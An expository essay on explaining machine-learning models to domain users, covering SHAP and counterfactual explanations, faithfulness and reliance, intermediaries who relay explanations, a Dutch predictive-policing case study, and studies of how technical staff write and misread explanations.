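# Explaining AI model behaviour to domain users when few people can interpret it

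## What a model explanation is and who needs one

An explanation of an AI model is an account, made for a person, of why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The field that produces such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. An engineer at a wind farm, for example, might need an explanation. Sensors on each turbine record temperatures, vibration and wind, and a model uses these readings to estimate the probability that the turbine's brake pad will fail in the coming weeks. If the output for one turbine is 0.80, where the average is 0.20, the engineer must decide whether to send a crew up. The climb is expensive and can be dangerous, but a failed pad means repairs and lost production. The engineer knows how brakes wear but has no training in machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past data instead of following rules that somebody wrote.

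The figures above are invented, but *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a real model of this kind. It takes in around 1,400 features, as practitioners call a model's inputs, and uses XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees and adds up their scores. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests that anybody can follow. Their sum is hard to follow because the effect of a single temperature reading depends on tests of other readings scattered across the trees. Technical staff, the data scientists and engineers who build the model, could print every threshold in it, but this would bring the engineer using the model no nearer to a decision.

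Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler approximation to explain it. An approximation leaves things out, and a reader who cannot inspect the original model has no easy way of knowing what is missing.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the model's prediction for one turbine this morning. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many cases, such as which sensors matter most to its predictions across the fleet. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches local methods to the people who act on outputs or are affected by them, and global methods to developers and auditors. That is a fair rule of thumb, though the turbine engineers wanted both, because broad patterns in the data help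 them plan long-term improvements.

Two forms of local explanation are common. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output, so the engineer might see a large share for brake temperature and a small one for vibration. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a person is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

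Counterfactuals look easy to read, but readers tend to infer more from them than they guarantee. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be accepted and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual supports neither assumption, because it guarantees a different result only if she has exactly $14,000 and nothing else changes, including her age. If the model is irregular enough, she could be refused again because her balance is slightly higher or she is a year older.

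Both forms are usually post-hoc explanations, computed by a separate method after training. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose structure lets a person see how it reached an output without a separate method. A checklist that adds up points for three sensor readings is a simple example, and additive models and concept models apply the same idea to harder tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a readable record of the model's reasoning, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

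### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is the best-known form of feature attribution. When Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at about thirty organisations, attributions of this family were already the most common they found. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Here the partners are the features and the proceeds are the difference between this output and the average one. The share of feature *i* is

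$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the output to expect when only the readings in *S* are known. The square bracket holds the change in that expectation when reading *i* joins the group. The fraction in front is a weight: if the readings arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. A share is therefore an average, over all possible orders, of how much a feature adds at the moment it arrives.

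In this example with invented numbers, the turbine model has just two inputs, brake temperature and vibration. The average risk is 0.20 when neither is known, 0.50 when only the brake temperature is known, 0.30 when only the vibration is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The two readings can arrive in either order, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order of arrival | Temperature adds | Vibration adds |
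|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Temperature receives 0.40 and vibration 0.20, which add up to exactly the 0.60 rise from 0.20 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also show that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two others: a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

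The mathematics does not settle what it means for a reading to be unknown. Suppose only the temperature is known. One can average the model's output over past records that had this temperature, or insert this temperature into past records regardless of their other readings and average over those, even when the combination is physically absurd. The most widely used package inserts values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two procedures agree when the features are independent of one another but can otherwise give very different shares, and sensors on the same brake are far from independent. On Sarpong and Commey's account, a SHAP value reported without the procedure is not fully defined.

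Other attribution methods make different choices, so their results differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering of features, 0 no relation). They add, reasonably, that much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different things, so it does not show that any of them is broken. This is still little help to an engineer with two conflicting charts.

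### What the engineer cannot learn from the shares

An attribution does not by itself show cause, although that is the most tempting way to read it. A share of 0.40 for temperature does not mean that heat is wearing out the pad, because the heat may be a symptom of a pad that already drags or of something else missing from the model's data. Sarpong and Commey list claims of this sort from published research, including that a feature "caused" a prediction and that it matters more for the underlying phenomenon. They find that no standard attribution method supports these claims without strong extra assumptions.

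Even the direction of a share can mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts diabetes from inputs that include a measurement and a separate factor. Diabetes and the factor can each raise the measurement. When the factor is high, it receives a negative share, as though it protected the patient. The share is negative because the factor is another possible reason for the raised measurement, which makes diabetes less likely. The same could happen on the wind farm. Hot weather heats the brake, so it may receive a negative share in a model that uses both air and brake temperatures. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that hot weather protects the brake pads.

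The share also doesn't measure how far the risk would drop if the brake were cooler. In the worked example, removing the temperature reading lowers the expected risk from 0.80 to 0.30. This fall of 0.50 is larger than the temperature's share of 0.40 because the two readings reinforce each other and SHAP splits their joint effect between them. Günther and colleagues show a starker case with a model of heart disease. When they raise one patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the prediction falls, even though the SHAP values for age rise with age across similar patients. The prediction falls because changing the age also shifts the shares of the other features. A doctor who saw only the SHAP values for age would naturally think that the model rates older patients as riskier.

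The engineer also has to decide what to do, weighing the cost and danger of a climb against the cost of a failed pad and the chance of preventing it. The 0.80 is part of that comparison, but the 0.40 and the 0.20 are relevant only if they help the engineer judge whether to believe the 0.80.

The shares don't show whether the model's output is right, because they add up to that output either way. If the temperature sensor is faulty, temperature still receives its 0.40. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a cancer model whose explanation highlights the hospital's name on the scan. The explanation accurately reflects a faulty model. It could still be very useful if it reaches someone who knows that a hospital's name has no bearing on a tumour. An engineer who remembers that a technician replaced the temperature sensor last week is in the same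 position. Oversight, the ability of people to notice that a model is wrong and to correct, override or stop it, depends on combining knowledge of the model with knowledge of the domain.

### Who asks, and what they ask

At a 2020 workshop on explainable machine learning, engineers, lawyers, designers and policymakers discussed a complaint that technical definitions of explanation leave out what needs explaining, to whom and why (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*). An explanation that helps one person may not help another, as Gilpin and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car was avoiding a person. A court wants to know who is responsible for the crash.

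Dhar and colleagues group the people involved with a model by their knowledge of the field and of the technology. The table below follows their scheme and adds the intermediary, who interprets a model's output and explains it to others. Zytek and colleagues call this person a "bridge".

| Role | Knowledge | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Strong on machine learning, weak on the field | Where does the model go wrong, and how can we fix it? |
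| Intermediaries | Some of each | What can I safely tell the people who must decide? |
| Domain users, such as doctors, engineers and loan officers | Strong on the field, no training in machine learning | Should I act on this output, in this case? |
| Affected persons, such as patients and loan applicants | Usually little of either | Why this decision about me, was it fair, and what would change it? |
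| Auditors and regulators | Some of each | Does the system meet the rules across all cases, and who answers for a failure? |

The same person can fit several rows of the table. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. Several did not care how the system worked. Others needed to understand it well enough to explain it to somebody else, which demands more than satisfying oneself. One of them described giving a commander an answer while admitting, "I do not really know how this answer came out". The sample is small and leans towards defence and intelligence work, so it cannot show how common any of this is, but it does suggest that the table is more useful for classifying questions than people.

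The intermediary's role involves two steps that Zhong (2026) separates in *GFGE*: making sense of evidence about a model, and giving an account of it to another person. Running an explanation method completes neither step. When an analyst reads a SHAP chart and then writes to the engineer, each interprets what they read from a different background, so the engineer may come away with a different meaning from the one the analyst intended.

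The EU's AI Act treats two of these audiences separately. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation from that organisation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously harms their interests. According to Günther and colleagues, the suppliers' duties take effect in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

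### Terms for judging an explanation

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determined the model's output. If the engineer reads that temperature drove the alert, and the alert disappears when technical staff replace the temperature with an ordinary value, that is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must be inaccurate somewhere, and for asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use.

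Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to its reader. "The pad is dragging and has heated the caliper" will convince most turbine engineers, even if the model actually responded to the turbine's age. Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need one. The warning applies with some force to self-explanations, the accounts that language models write of their own answers, because these models are good at writing fluent prose.

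A more practical test is simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. For example, an engineer who has read the explanation for one turbine might try to predict the model's output for its neighbour, which is equally hot but vibrates less. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person studies one complete case and predicts the output after the input is changed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model makes the predictions.

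Better user decisions are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

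The remaining two terms describe what people do with an output. Overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, as when the engineer sends a crew up to a sound brake pad because the model raised an alert. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, as when the engineer dismisses the alert and the pad fails. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, cautions against counting how often people agree with a model, because that count includes both good and bad acceptances. Researchers also need to know what each person thought before seeing the output and whether the model was correct.

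*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) took this approach with teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI (underreliance), and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show which error hurt the teams more. The teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one, and underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the systems agreed with a team's mistake.

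## How specialist staff pass explanations to domain users

In the wind-turbine deployment that Zytek and colleagues describe, a brake-pad alert can pass through three teams. A monitoring and analysis team watches the live data with the model's help. When it finds a problem, it sends a summary with charts and explanations to the operations and maintenance team, which decides what to do. If the risk is serious, operations informs the crew at the wind farm, who investigate on site and may call in a contractor for the repair. The monitoring team is the intermediary, and the operations engineers are the main domain users. The site crew are also domain users if they review the prediction themselves, but sometimes they just carry out what operations suggests.

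An operations engineer might read in a summary that the model predicts the brake pad on turbine 50 will fail because the brake caliper has become hotter. Somebody had to pick caliper temperature out of about 1,400 inputs, but the engineer doesn't see that work.

### From the model to the decision and back

Technical staff first choose an explanation method and run it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them data scientists, from 20 companies about how their organisations make models understandable. One practitioner in finance had tried LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple model to similar cases, and found that the results changed greatly from run to run. He found SHAP more consistent but did not say it was good enough.

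When specialist staff run an explanation method, they produce evidence about the model that the people who receive the explanation could not produce themselves. Their choice of method also determines which question that evidence answers. If they compute feature attributions, a loan officer who wanted to know what would change a decision instead learns how much each input contributed to it.

The intermediary then selects and rewords. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features, or even for the top ten if they couldn't act on them. It took several discussions to settle on features that the doctors considered relevant and could act on. The list is shorter and more useful, but it no longer shows which features most influenced the model's predictions. For example, a patient's age may account for much of a prediction but be left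 off the list because doctors can't change it.

The domain user makes a decision by combining the model's probability with information the model lacks, such as the cost of a climb or a patient's wishes. Much of the remaining information about uncertainty is lost at this point. The site crew hear about a problem and its suspected cause, but may never learn whether the model's risk estimate was 0.80 or 0.99.

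Domain users' questions go back through the same specialist staff, often slowly. A physician working on hospital models described feedback meetings about every three weeks, repeated "over, and over, and over again". When a model in use behaves oddly, the fault may lie in its input data, and a data engineer at a bank said that checking past records could take several days. Other questions are never asked. Some interviewees spoke of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that people who build models find it hard to tell what their colleagues don't know.

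Hong and colleagues divide the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are domain experts, product managers and auditors who test a model against what they know, and consumers are the people who work with its output. If a hospital consults one doctor as a breaker and then gives the finished tool to fifty others, the explanations will answer the first doctor's questions, which the others may not share.

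### Why the turbine developers work through bridges

In an earlier project, a model for child welfare screening, Zytek and colleagues at first hoped to work directly with the call screeners who would use it. The screeners had little time for feedback alongside their own work, and without experience of machine learning they found it hard to say which explanations would help them. The developers knew too little about child welfare to work with the screeners without help. Social scientists who understood both child welfare and its use of models ended up organising the contact between the two groups.

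These social scientists were the first of the "bridges", whom Zytek and colleagues compare to product managers in software companies. A bridge need not be an expert in machine learning but should know how the field uses it and where it falls short. Bridges can also try out an interface before users see it and suggest concrete changes. At the turbine company, the monitoring team does this job, and the developers revise the interface until that team approves it. This saves the operations engineers a lot of time, but the monitoring team needs the explanations least.

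The child welfare project also turned the developers against relying on formal user studies. Screeners often had to take part outside working hours, and a laboratory study could not capture the full complexity of their decisions. For the turbines, Zytek and colleagues proposed to track the company's own performance figures in live use for one to three months and compare them with similar periods in the past. They considered three measures:

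- the total time that turbines stand still;
- the number of brake-pad failures, compared with the number of inspections in person;
- the share of alerts sent to operations that somebody investigates further.

Downtime has many other causes, and only about one brake pad a month fails across all the turbines, so neither of the first two measures was likely to show much in the time available. The developers leaned towards the third measure, which is easy to track. However, a more persuasive summary would raise it whether or not the alerts were right, so on its own it cannot distinguish better judgement from overreliance. Recording how many investigations found a worn pad would help. The 2023 paper sets out a plan but reports no results, so the argument for bridges rests on the developers' experience.

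### How often explanations reach domain users

Three years earlier, Bhatt and colleagues had found that explanations seldom reached an operations team. They spoke to about fifty people. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods and who mainly wanted help finding out why models performed badly. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, mostly described explanations already in use. The most common readers were machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models and check them before release. Domain experts came second. Of the eight uses Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

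Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations were not reaching "end users", a term they apply both to people who make decisions with a model and to people affected by those decisions. But at the company that supplied explanations for loan officers, decision-makers could see the attributions, while applicants could not. The researchers interviewed data scientists, engineers, executives and academics, so the study does not show how domain users interpreted the explanations they did receive.

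The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the technical team. Many explanations conflicted with what experts knew, partly because models learn spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis. One company trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, but the model relied on their mouths, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. An explanation that shows this can help an engineer fix the model but would only confuse a user.

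Computing time was another obstacle. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy, but the calculation was too slow to be practical. When the company did run it, the influential drivers were often outliers who affected everybody's price. Organisations also worried that explanations could expose private training data or help outsiders copy the model.

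Many organisations were unclear about why they wanted explanations, and some treated explainability as a formality. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that organisations identify who will read the explanations, ask them what they need, and find out how they will use what they are given. A loan officer who only wants to check one output needs a different explanation from an officer whose corrections will be fed back into the model.

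Some organisations had experts evaluate explanations before users saw them. At the loan company, risk analysts checked before launch that the model relied on the same features a person would use. This is a sensible way to catch an absurd model, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model. If a lender releases only the explanations that match its experts' intuition, its loan officers will rarely see the ones that should worry them.

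Newer evidence suggests that passing explanations to end users is still hard. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Fifteen reported difficulty explaining results to end users, and the same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Their goals included increasing trust (20 respondents) and debugging (18). Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Only four had run a user study. About three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

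For *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found new methods in 77% of them and user studies in 11%. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of practitioners who work with language technology, likewise lists judging the quality and effectiveness of explanations among the main challenges. These studies covered different people and questions from the 2020 studies, so they can't establish a trend. They also don't measure how many domain users receive explanations, which would be the most useful figure.

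### Predictive policing in the Netherlands

The Dutch police used intelligence officers as intermediaries, with much the same task as the turbine company's monitoring team. For *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), Waardenburg followed the officers at one station from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed them for 565 hours and interviewed 33 people, including data scientists, police managers and patrol officers. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva also published the study as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2021).

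The model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided the country into squares 125 metres across and predicted a week ahead where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It learned from three years of records, using 28 variables about past crime and 19 about the population, such as average house prices. The results appeared as coloured squares on a map, but the managers who allocated patrols hardly ever looked at the map. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

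Until then, the intelligence officers had looked things up in police databases for their colleagues, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology. After a trial in five cities, evaluators suggested that these officers update the predictions with local news, add context and explain why each crime was likely. The data scientists assumed the officers could do this without knowing how the model worked.

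At first the officers were what Waardenburg calls messengers. To prepare the weekly overview, they made 168 selections from a menu and turned each coloured square into a line of text with the crime, day, time and neighbourhood. They understood neither the predictions nor the managers' needs, so they thought it safest to leave nothing out. The managers did not know what was behind the predictions, although one officer assumed that they probably did. The managers also found the list too long and too vague to use.

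The officers then set out to become interpreters, so they had to learn about both the model and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why the model had marked a square. One officer explained that the reason affected how the police should respond. If a prediction was based on past crimes, extra patrols might help, but if it was based on the area's wealth, it made more sense to warn residents to improve their locks. The data scientists replied that it was hard to see why the algorithm made a prediction, and sent a list of variables that didn't show which ones had mattered in a particular case.

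This answer is questionable. CAS used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Hong and colleagues count logistic regression among the models whose logic people can follow. One officer said that even the top three variables behind each prediction would help, and the data scientists could in principle have ranked them from the weights and the values for that square. The ranking would have needed careful interpretation because many of the variables overlap. Waardenburg attributes the officers' difficulty to the opacity of machine learning, citing the size of the dataset and the number of predictions. The distance between the two departments seems at least as good an explanation.

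Left to themselves, the officers searched the police records for the reasons behind CAS's predictions and found what looked like real faults. CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning. When people come home from work to a burgled house, the police report gives the whole time they were away, perhaps 8:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that the model apparently used only the starting time, and they proposed a different calculation. The data scientists answered that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, the lead data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

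The officers had more success with the police. They went through printed predictions with patrol officers and asked what might be happening in each place. They also learned that managers wanted as little text as possible. They cut the number of time slots from an average of 28 to five and the number of locations from 56 to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries where there had been none the week before, and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts.

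The intermediaries also added possible suspects because managers had asked for them. This brought back data about individuals, which the police had deliberately kept out of CAS to prevent profiling.

Managers liked the new version and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. The station won an award when burglaries fell by 47% in a year. Managers largely credited the algorithm, although Waardenburg points out that the fall may have had other causes. The officers could now convincingly explain why a neighbourhood might attract burglars, but they still did not know why the model had selected it.

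In their last role, as curators, the officers put the model aside. Their department head encouraged them to use their own expertise, and the local IT desk built them an Excel tool for coding and searching police reports. The tool showed patterns in past crimes but made no predictions. The officers now identified problems themselves and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched.

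By this stage, police managers received a single slide with a short recommendation and no source. One slide advised them to test road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights and named the locations. The head of intelligence had told his staff to keep the choice of tools away from management. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations and usually followed the advice. They did not know that the officers had replaced the predictions, and one manager said CAS helped give direction to police work. The data scientists believed the officers were making CAS's predictions meaningful.

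The police phased out CAS from December 2025. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, describes the human role as combining the system's results with other police information to recommend where to send people. That description would fit the interpreters and, more loosely, the curators. In El Abassi and Van Weel's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the justice minister told parliament that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He added that it fell short of current standards and was not worth the effort of repairing. Waardenburg heard intelligence officers at regional and national meetings stress the need to replace predictions, so the practice may have spread beyond one station. Where it did, managers who thought they were judging CAS were judging the officers' work.

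### The influence that intermediaries gain

The police managers could not use the full list of predictions, so somebody had to make it usable. A good intermediary supplies context that no explanation method contains and can answer follow-up questions. Talking with users can also improve the model. One head of machine learning told Hong and colleagues that her team turned users' expectations into constraints, so she could guarantee, for example, that higher grades would never count against an applicant. Another interviewee said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly treats explanation as teamwork, and adds that organisations must give people enough time to consider what they hear.

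Trust between colleagues can, however, take the place of checking. The data scientist who had tried LIME gradually won the trust of internal audit, legal and compliance staff with charts and explanations. His team then had more freedom to choose types of model and faced less demanding monitoring. The team may have earned this, but the reviewers' confidence in him is weak evidence that his next model will be sound. Intermediaries may also have interests of their own. Bank representatives who explain refusals to customers want to grant more loans, and Hong and colleagues heard that they look for explanations that show how to turn a refusal into an approval.

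The Dutch officers were right to question the model, and doing so was a kind of oversight. But the data scientists did not act on the faults the officers reported, and the managers went on trusting a system that their own staff had stopped using. The officers sometimes compared their own results with those of CAS, but Waardenburg reports no measurement of which worked better, so we cannot tell whether policing improved or suffered.

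Waardenburg recommends clear limits on the intermediary's role, backed by regulation and close monitoring, and wants developers and domain experts to work together from the start. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the original predictions next to the advice, with a note of what the intermediary had removed, added or replaced. An auditor could have read this note even if inattentive managers might not have.

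## Why explanations written by technical staff often fail their readers

When the Dutch intelligence officers asked why their model had marked a square on the map, the data scientists sent a list of variables that did not answer the question. The data scientists had not been trying to write for police officers, so the episode doesn't show how well technical staff explain a model when that is their task. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave that task to 194 graduate students on a course about building software with machine learning. Each student spent about eight hours explaining a medical device to people outside the field.

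### Two experiments with an eye-screening device

The device was hypothetical, though companies sell similar ones. It graded diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Participants received a trained model and a set of images, and had to produce a global explanation, such as a handbook describing the product, and a local explanation of a single diagnosis, such as a printed handout.

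These students resembled junior technical staff. Of those on the course, 63% had done data science in a job, an internship or research, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. They had received 160 minutes of lectures on explanation and transparency, two readings and an 80-minute lab, mostly about technical methods, with a brief warning that different readers need different things.

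Participants also had to follow a written policy. In the first experiment, 124 of them received one of six versions. The short version was a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation. The long version added requirements such as describing the system's limitations and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level, which American pupils reach at about 13. Each length came with one of two purposes (helping people work with AI, or preserving their dignity) or with none. Participants chose their own readers and assessed their own compliance.

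The second experiment took place the following semester with 70 new participants. All of them received the long policy, and their grade depended on following it. They also learned that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout was for patients.

The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their version asked for it, and few named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required it. They seem to have written what they already knew how to write. Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but even then only 20% of participants stated which personal data the model had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Some told users to report problems but gave no contact. In the first experiment, participants often said they had complied when they plainly had not,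 and one objected that engineers should be building systems instead of "writing up documentation".

Only four of the local explanations met the required reading level, and no participant met it in both documents. The researchers measured it with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The formula measures length, not meaning. The words "diabetic retinopathy" alone add nine syllables, so a clear handout can easily fail. The researchers' own reading of the documents is better evidence of what went wrong.

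### Four kinds of failure

Nahar and colleagues sorted the problems into four types, and a single document could have several. The rarest problem was that even an expert could not interpret the explanation, which occurred in 7% of local and 12% of global explanations. One participant ran SHAP on an eye image and printed the resulting values for the top row of pixels as a list. Another drew a chart that attributed the diagnosis to items such as "image_embedding_973", one of the numbers that software had produced from the picture.

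About 88% of solutions required knowledge of machine learning, by far the most common failure the researchers found. Almost every local explanation in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye image, but nearly half left the highlighting unexplained. Handbooks contained confusion matrices (tables of a model's right and wrong answers). Nurses would have been more familiar with sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy people that a test classifies correctly. Some participants tried to use plain language, but they used it to explain what a surrogate model is (a simple model that stands in for a complex one), which is of no use to a patient.

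Patients would have needed medical knowledge to understand 22% of the local explanations, which used words such as "neovascularization" and "microaneurysms" without defining them. The course had taught the participants nothing about the disease, so many were probably repeating terms they had just looked up.

Sixty-six percent of participants described the model but ignored the situation in which someone would use it. Some handbooks listed the model's accuracy for different groups of patients but didn't advise nurses to take more care with groups for which it was less accurate. Few handouts explained what the result meant for the patient or what to do next.

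This was the only failure that became significantly less common in the second experiment, and the drop was mainly in the handbooks. About 24% of handbooks still had it, compared with 79% of handouts. The policy required participants to cover limitations, misuse and reporting, so even those who only wanted to meet the requirements had to think about the clinic. But participants in the second experiment also knew who their readers were, which could explain some of the improvement even without grading.

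### What the better explanations contained

The better handbooks described the model's errors as false positives and false negatives and explained its weaknesses, so that a nurse would know when to question it. One of the better handouts listed the patient's details and diagnosis, then explained in two sentences that abnormal blood vessels were growing in the retina and could lead to blindness. It ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." These three sentences score at about grade 11 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, well above the policy's limit, so the count of four passes probably understates the handouts' quality.

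The summary does not mention how the model reached its result. Clinicians who spoke to the researchers preferred handouts even shorter than the good ones, without a highlighted image that patients must learn to read. The researchers say a patient needs the result, the personal data used, the next step and someone to contact with doubts. They suggest that reference photographs of each stage of the disease could replace the highlighted image.

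A short, confident handout seems right for a patient who is about to see a specialist. A nurse who has to decide whether to believe the model's grade needs more, because the handout would look the same if the grade were wrong. Reference photographs would help, since the nurse could compare them with the patient's image.

The researchers judged these documents themselves, without nurses or patients. They had interviewed clinicians, patients and regulators first, but acknowledge that they may be more critical than ordinary users. When two of them rated the same 40 documents for the failure types, they agreed almost perfectly. This shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but not whether a nurse would have been confused. The participants were students who had no access to clinicians, whom a medical device company could have consulted, but they had just studied explanation methods,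 which many working engineers have not. The 88% is therefore an informed estimate for one task, though patients are very unlikely to have understood the pixel values.

### Data scientists misread explanations too

The students mostly understood their tools but failed to consider their readers. Technical staff can also misunderstand the explanation itself, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They trained models on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

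Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model using either SHAP or an additive model that shows the effect of each input as a separate curve. Only four noticed anything odd about age, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

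The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Everyone had access to a tutorial. When asked what the score on a local explanation represented, 5.6% described it accurately and 16.4% partly. More than half did not understand it, and many of them took it for the model's prediction. Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a favourable rating.

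People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Some of them still relied on intuition, and one with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

These results are six years old, but later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that adding interactive elements, which designers often use to make people think more carefully, did not help practitioners. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), based on observations of and interviews with 23 data scientists, found that novices were driven by curiosity, while experts worked efficiently and cautiously. That fits the earlier finding about experience.

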